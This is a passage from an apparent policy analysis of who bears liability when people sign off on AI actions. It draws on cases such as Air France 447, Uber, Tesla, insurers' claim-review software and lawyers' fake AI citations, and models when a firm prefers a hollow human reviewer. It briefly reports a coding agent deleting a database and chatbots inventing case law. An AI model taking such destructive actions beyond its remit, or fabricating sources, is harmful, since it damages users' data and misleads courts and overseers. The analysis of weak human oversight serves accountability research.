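The directive also weakens the argument that a warning shifts responsibility to the user. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and makers must allow for foreseeable misuse, including a machine operator's "lack of concentration". A court could apply the same reasoning to an approver who stops reading permission prompts. But the maker could answer that people are entitled to expect less of a tool sold for use under supervision. No court has yet decided this.

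Makers can't exclude this liability by contract, but many of the harms in the earlier cases fall outside it. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A business couldn't use it to claim for a database that a coding agent deleted. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes a similar gap for financial losses, noting that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear those an AI agent causes.

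EU countries have to turn the directive into national law by 9 December. As of June 2026, only Hungary had done so, while ten others had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. In October 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were split over whether to revive the separate AI liability rules that the Commission had withdrawn.

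### Did liability bring the limits?

The evidence suggests that LumineticsCore is narrow mainly because of its regulator and its market. Abràmoff and colleagues explain that primary care doctors may not feel comfortable judging a retina, so a test for their clinics had to work without them. The FDA authorised LumineticsCore for the patients and the task in the trial. With no doctor checking the result, clinics would have had good reason to ask who would pay for mistakes. The maker's acceptance of liability may therefore have helped sell the product, after the task had already set most of its limits.

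The other cases also suggest that limits can come without liability. Oxipit set a cautious threshold, although it has apparently made no public promise to pay. Developers tightly restrict coding agents by running them in a sandbox, but are still responsible for what the agents do. In Germany, Mercedes raised Drive Pilot's top speed to 95 km/h, with no reported change in who was responsible. The British Act requires a car to be authorised for particular places and circumstances before anyone in it can claim the immunity.

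Liability could still help keep limits in place, because a maker who expects to pay for errors has a reason to refuse a profitable but riskier use even if a regulator would allow it. Showing this would require a case in which a maker kept a limit after the regulator relaxed it, and none of these products provides one.

The commercial results are mixed. LumineticsCore has found customers, and AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports that the medical imaging company Sectra has bought ChestLink's maker. Drive Pilot failed. Its replacement can do more and works in more places, but it leaves the driver responsible.

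The limits may explain much of the difference. A clinic that wants to screen people with diabetes loses little if the software can do nothing else, but a driver who has paid thousands for Drive Pilot can't use it on most trips. Eye specialists and radiologists are expensive, so software that works without them also saves a clinic or hospital money. Mercedes saves nothing by letting a private car's owner look away, because the owner drives for free. Taxi companies have to pay their drivers, though, and Mercedes has begun road trials of a driverless S-Class taxi in Abu Dhabi.

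## What the cases share, and when sign-off liability produces hollow review

LumineticsCore has no approver, and its maker has agreed to pay for its errors. Most of the other systems had a person approve or monitor their actions, and when one failed, the blame and the cost often fell on different parties. The table compares the systems. Its catch rates come from experiments and trials, because nobody measured how often the approvers in the real incidents caught errors.

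| Case | Approver | Measured catch rate | Power to refuse | Who took the blame | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Pilots | About 45% of unannounced failures, by other pilots in a simulator | Yes | Pilots in the US press, later Airbus and Air France in court | Airbus and Air France (fines under appeal) |
| Uber test car | Employed driver | None | Yes | Mostly the driver | Uber, which settled with the victim's family |
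| Tesla in Key Largo | Car's owner | None | Yes | The driver (67%) and Tesla (33%), according to the jury | Tesla, if the $243 million judgment survives appeal; the driver settled separately |
| Google's photo flags | Moderators | None published | Yes | Google | Two fathers, who lost their accounts |
| Cigna and UnitedHealth | Insurers' doctors | None | On paper | The insurers | Mostly patients so far |
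| Diagnostic AI | Doctors | About 22% of the AI's errors in a lung-pathology trial | Yes | The doctor, in experiments with potential jurors | Unsettled, with very few judgments |
| Claude Code | Developers | 13.6% of planted commands | Yes | Nobody, since it was a test | Nobody, though the consumer terms make users responsible |
| Amazon's Kiro | Engineer | None | Unclear | "User error", according to Amazon | Amazon |

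Nearly all of these approvers could refuse, but all three measured catch rates are below 50%. The three tasks differ too much for the rates to be ranked, but the results suggest that the power to refuse helps little when approvers haven't noticed a problem.

### Four kinds of consequence

Public blame mostly went to people whose mistakes were visible, such as the pilots on the flight recorder and the Uber driver on video. But moderators and insurers' doctors make their many mistakes out of sight, and reporters mostly blamed the companies. This pattern comes from a handful of cases, some of which became well known because someone was unfairly blamed.

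Discipline is the hardest to trace because firms seldom publish it. The little that is known suggests that reviewers can face it for disagreeing with the software, not just for missing errors. Staff at naviHealth, for example, reportedly risked discipline if they departed too far from the software's prediction.

Criminal liability fell on different parties in the two transport cases that led to convictions. The Uber driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while Uber faced no charges. In France, the appeal court convicted the two companies.

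Damages mostly fell on companies, which have the money and often employ the approver. The clearest exception is the Tesla owner, a customer whose share of the compensatory damages Tesla did not have to pay.

Liability sinks are therefore a concern mainly where the approver is a customer or an outside professional, or where victims rarely file claims. We can calculate how much protection from liability a firm needs before a hollow review becomes its cheapest option.

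### When a nominal approver is the cheapest option

The following firm is invented, and so are its figures, except for a 13.6% catch rate borrowed from the Claude Code test. Its software takes a million actions a year. If nobody stopped them, 100 of those actions would each cause $50,000 of harm, or $5 million in total. The firm can deal with this in three ways:

- It can hire a nominal approver for $50,000 a year, who catches 13.6% of the harmful actions. One person working 2,000 hours has about seven seconds for each action.
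- It can pay $2 million for careful review, which catches 80%. That buys 40 people at the same salary, who have nearly five minutes for each action.
- It can spend $1 million on a bounded design that prevents 90% of the harm and needs no signature.

The firm's total cost is what it spends on safety plus its retained share of the harm that still happens. Suppose that a signature cuts the retained share to 20%, with the approver or the victims bearing the rest:

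| Option | Harm that still happens | Firm's cost if it pays for all harm | Firm's cost if a signature cuts its share to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal approver | $4.32m | $4.37m | $0.91m |
| Careful review | $1.0m | $3.0m | $2.2m |
| Bounded design, unsigned | $0.5m | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| Bounded design plus nominal approver | $0.43m | $1.48m | $1.14m |

If the firm pays for all harm, it chooses the bounded design. Adding the nominal approver saves it a little more, because he or she catches slightly more harm than he or she costs. If a signature cuts the firm's share of the harm to 20%, the nominal approver alone becomes the cheapest option.

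Choosing the nominal approver over the unsigned bounded design saves the firm about $590,000 a year, but raises the combined cost to the firm, the approver and the victims from $1.5 million to $4.37 million. A manager who compares only the firm's own costs will choose the nominal approver, even if nobody at the firm wants a scapegoat.

The firm's choice depends on the fraction *r* of the harm that it still bears after a signature. The nominal approver costs the firm 0.05 + 4.32*r* million dollars and the unsigned bounded design costs it 1.5 million, so the firm prefers the nominal approver when *r* is below about 34%. If it can also get a signature for the bounded design, it prefers the nominal approver alone only when *r* is below about 26%.

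Careful review is never the cheapest option in this example. Doctors and lawyers often do work where nobody can build useful limits. In such work, the firm would have to choose between the two kinds of review, and it would pay for careful review only if its retained share were above about 59%.

The example omits several things that could change the result:

- **Reputation.** If every harmful incident also cost the firm about $7,700 in lost business, the unsigned bounded design would become as cheap as the nominal approver even at a 20% share.
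- **Insurance.** An insurer that measured catch rates could charge more for a hollow review. One that didn't would make the firm care less about the harm.
- **Contracts.** A large customer may insist that the maker pays for errors, while a small one may have to accept the maker's disclaimer.
- **Approvers who demand pay or refuse.** The nominal approver and the victims together bear about $3.46 million of expected harm. An approver who would really have to pay all of that should refuse the job or ask for $3.46 million more a year. Paying it would bring the firm's cost back to $4.37 million.

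So the nominal approver is cheap only if they don't know about the risk, have too little bargaining power to object, or could never pay the damages. If the approver can't pay, the victims bear the loss.

The example also ignores legal duties that a signature can satisfy or avoid, which matter more to Cigna and to New York's employers than damages do. Cigna's own estimate for the nerve test is the closest real counterpart to this calculation, because a proper review would probably have cost more than the denials saved, but it is evidence only about the cost of review, not about blame.

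### Do lawyers check what they sign?

Making approvers liable for mistakes gives them a reason to look harder, so it might raise the catch rate above 13.6% and turn a nominal review into a careful one.

Lawyers who use AI are a good test of this. Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, and a lawyer who cites one in a filing is personally responsible for it. Few approvers are better placed to catch an error, since the lawyer can look up every citation, usually has time to do so, and can delete a fake one without asking anyone.

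Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. He notes that many more fake citations must exist. The list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, of which 1,492 were American.

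Most of the American cases involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the ones that involved lawyers:

| Year of decision | US cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

The risk was public throughout this period. In June 2023, a New York court imposed a $5,000 penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* over invented cases. Some lawyers still did not check their citations, despite the threat of sanctions.

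But these counts can't show how often lawyers check, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. If ten times as many lawyers used chatbots in 2025 as in 2024, errors could rise sharply even if lawyers had become more careful. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become better at spotting fakes.

The growth appears to have slowed. If lawyers' cases continued at the same pace, 2026 would end with about 465, a little over twice the 2025 total. In 2025, they increased almost fifteenfold. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the worldwide number of cases fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

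That seems to conflict with Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), which found that the problem was accelerating, based on 574 cases in American courts in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. Both can be right if the number of new cases peaked early in the year. The fall could be due to sanctions, better software or courts no longer writing about each incident, or some recent decisions may not be on the list yet.

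The sanctions are usually modest. Of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers, Vaquill found 116, or about 20%, marked as leading to a professional sanction. Only 158 had a dollar figure. The median was $3,000, and the figures could include the other side's legal fees. A lawyer who saves hours on every brief might accept that risk, especially since many fakes presumably go unnoticed.

The worst cases bring much heavier penalties. On 24 November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer, partly for dishonesty about four invented cases and partly for other ethical violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). Sanctions depend on honesty after a mistake as well as care beforehand, since several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had promptly admitted the error.

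Some lawyers fail to check citations even when a judge is already scrutinizing their work. In *Flycatcher*, a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. The judge ordered him to explain, and his reply contained another false citation, as did a later brief. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that he had put the original brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself.

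The judge entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost the case without a decision on the merits. In October 2026 she also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The client may be able to sue him for malpractice, but until then it bears much of the loss, even though it had hired him to do the checking.

A court can also consider how much chance a signer had to check. In a Delaware case described in Keckley's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (2026), a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of conduct, but sanctioned only two. The third was local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway. This outcome is close to what a fair rule for rushed approvers would produce.

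Liability may well make many lawyers more careful, but hundreds still missed errors they could have found by looking up a case. The invented firm's nominal approver has seven seconds and nothing to look up, so liability can do much less to improve the review. The experiments on automation bias also suggest that accountability has limited effect, since it reduced students' errors but made no clear difference to professional pilots.

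The sanctions also do not penalize the software's maker. Vaquill quotes a federal appeals court's warning that the risk remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers", after a lawyer admitted using one. The court was saying that lawyers must check whatever tool they use. This requirement is reasonable, but it gives the tool's maker no direct reason to prevent invented citations.

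### Responsible without a real choice

The lawyers had a choice but neglected it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how using software to remove most of people's choices affects their sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to respond to each. The screen always showed six actions, but the software let participants select all six, four, two or only one, depending on their group. They could also reject every action.

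In the first nine emergencies, the software always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before they rated their responsibility for it.

People with only one permitted action felt less responsible than everyone else, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. People with one option also made better decisions than the others, while those with two did no better than those with six.

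The improvement with one option was almost guaranteed, because the software was always right in those nine rounds. A participant could go wrong only by rejecting the correct action or running out of time. The drone would have done at least as well without a human. Faas and colleagues ask whether oversight should be mandatory when the design leaves the overseer nothing useful to decide.

The result for two options is more troubling because a firm could give its approver one extra button, which would make the approver feel responsible without making the system safer. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and say these should not satisfy the EU's AI Act.

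The experiment measured how responsible participants felt, not how much others would blame them, and participants faced no real consequences. The paper is also inconsistent about the software's share of responsibility. According to the abstract, participants' judgments of the AI did not change between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between one option and six.

Some workers have even less choice than the drone supervisors. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 Americans who used AI systems at work. The six doctors could accept or reject what the software suggested. The five bank employees told customers about loan decisions that software had already made. For the five in management, software set schedules or made recommendations that people were expected to follow.

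Lee and colleagues call the bank employees' situation an *accountability-authority asymmetry*, in which a worker must answer for a decision that software has partly or fully taken over. The employees had nothing to approve, but they could still become moral crumple zones, at least in the eyes of a customer who had just lost a house purchase.

SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog post that describes the study, quotes one of these workers as saying, "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." They wanted explanations they could pass on, and a way to report circumstances the software couldn't detect, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency. One manager said that departing from the software's recommendation "feels like the decision that needs defending", so refusing carries a mild penalty.

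Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Each of the three roles also came from a different kind of work, so banking itself may explain some of what the bank employees said. But SmarterArticles also cites a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which found workers defending AI decisions they had not made.

### Naming an accountable person

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published the views of 29 AI experts on who should answer for AI agents. According to SmarterArticles, 72% agreed that governance that treats agents as "autonomous decision makers" will fail. The article then advised companies to name "a human accountable for every decision".

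The experts didn't vote on that advice, so the 72% shouldn't count as support for it. Someone can think that software can't be responsible and also that a single employee shouldn't be. The paper also recommends that responsibility extend to the developers and the company that uses the agent, which suggests some awareness of the problem.

Whether the advice helps depends on who the named person is. In the invented firm, the one person accountable for a million decisions could be the nominal approver or the executive who decided that seven seconds was enough. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* quotes Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make, who wants a named owner for every important AI workflow. The article adds that the owner must be able to change or suspend the workflow. It makes more sense to hold an owner with that power responsible for the limits than to blame whoever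 gave the final approval.

Many companies have apparently not settled who should be responsible when an AI agent makes a serious mistake. Researchers at the Wharton School surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders on this question. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that about a quarter would hold the employee who used the agent responsible, another quarter the employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. About 10% chose the vendor.

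In the same survey, 48% of respondents said they let AI do work but require a person to approve it first, according to *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. Only 17% let AI act by itself with monitoring or spot checks. Jeremy Korst, who co-wrote the study, said that when he asked senior leaders who was responsible, they most often answered that they had never thought about it.

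That is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that companies usually install approvers to have somebody to blame. Leaders who have never considered who is responsible can hardly have planned that, but they can still end up with the same arrangement because adding an approval step is easy and looks prudent.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to make the firm bear a larger share of the harm. In the invented example, a firm that bears more than about 34% would choose the bounded design without anyone telling it how to build one. The EU's new product liability rules move in this direction for injury and some other harms.

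California's AB 316 has been in force since January 2026. Software Architecture Gathering's *Accountability, Agency, and the Humans Left Holding the Liability* (2026), a description of a conference talk, says that the law stops a company from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. As described, the law does not stop a company from blaming the person who approved the AI's action, so it might make a human's sign-off more valuable to the company.

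Giving the firm a higher share of liability also works only if victims claim compensation. Suppose the law makes the invented firm liable for everything, but only one victim in five claims. The firm can then expect to pay about $0.91 million in total with the nominal approver and $1.1 million with the bounded design, so it keeps the nominal approver. To cancel this effect, each successful claimant would have to receive five times the harm. Punitive damages can do that in principle, but juries don't set them by this formula, and the award against Tesla was only about twice the harm. For small harms that few people contest, such as a $350 medical bill, fines from a regulator would probably work better than lawsuits.

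Another remedy is to give the firm credit for human review only to the extent that it can prove the review catches errors. If the firm's retained share fell by exactly the catch rate, the nominal approver would reduce that share only to 86.4%, and the firm's cost would be $3.78 million. Careful review would cost the firm $2.2 million and the bounded design without sign-off $1.5 million, so the firm would again choose the bounded design.

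If the credit moved liability to the approver, the best reviewers would unfairly bear the largest share of the blame for the few errors they missed. A better credit would lower the firm's fine or lighten its regulatory duties, but leave the firm liable for damages.

Planted errors would measure the catch rate precisely enough for this. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%, clearly above 13.6%. Someone other than the firm should choose the errors.

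The approval rate alone doesn't show whether review is hollow. Hvizdalova suggests that people who approve 99% of what an AI system proposes are probably rubber-stamping it, but a perfect reviewer at the invented firm would approve 99.99%. To get below 99%, reviewers there would have to refuse thousands of harmless actions.

The remaining option is to protect the approver's right to refuse. This takes few resources and would help people like the naviHealth staff who reportedly risked discipline for disagreeing. But almost every approver in the comparison table could already reject individual actions, so giving them that right would do little to raise catch rates.

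A right to refuse the role itself could do more. If the nominal approver could decline to sign anything they had not had five minutes to read, the firm would need either 40 reviewers or tighter limits on the system, and the limits would be cheaper. But people who need their jobs seldom use such rights. Even the local lawyer in Delaware, who had a professional duty to check, let a last-minute brief go to the court.
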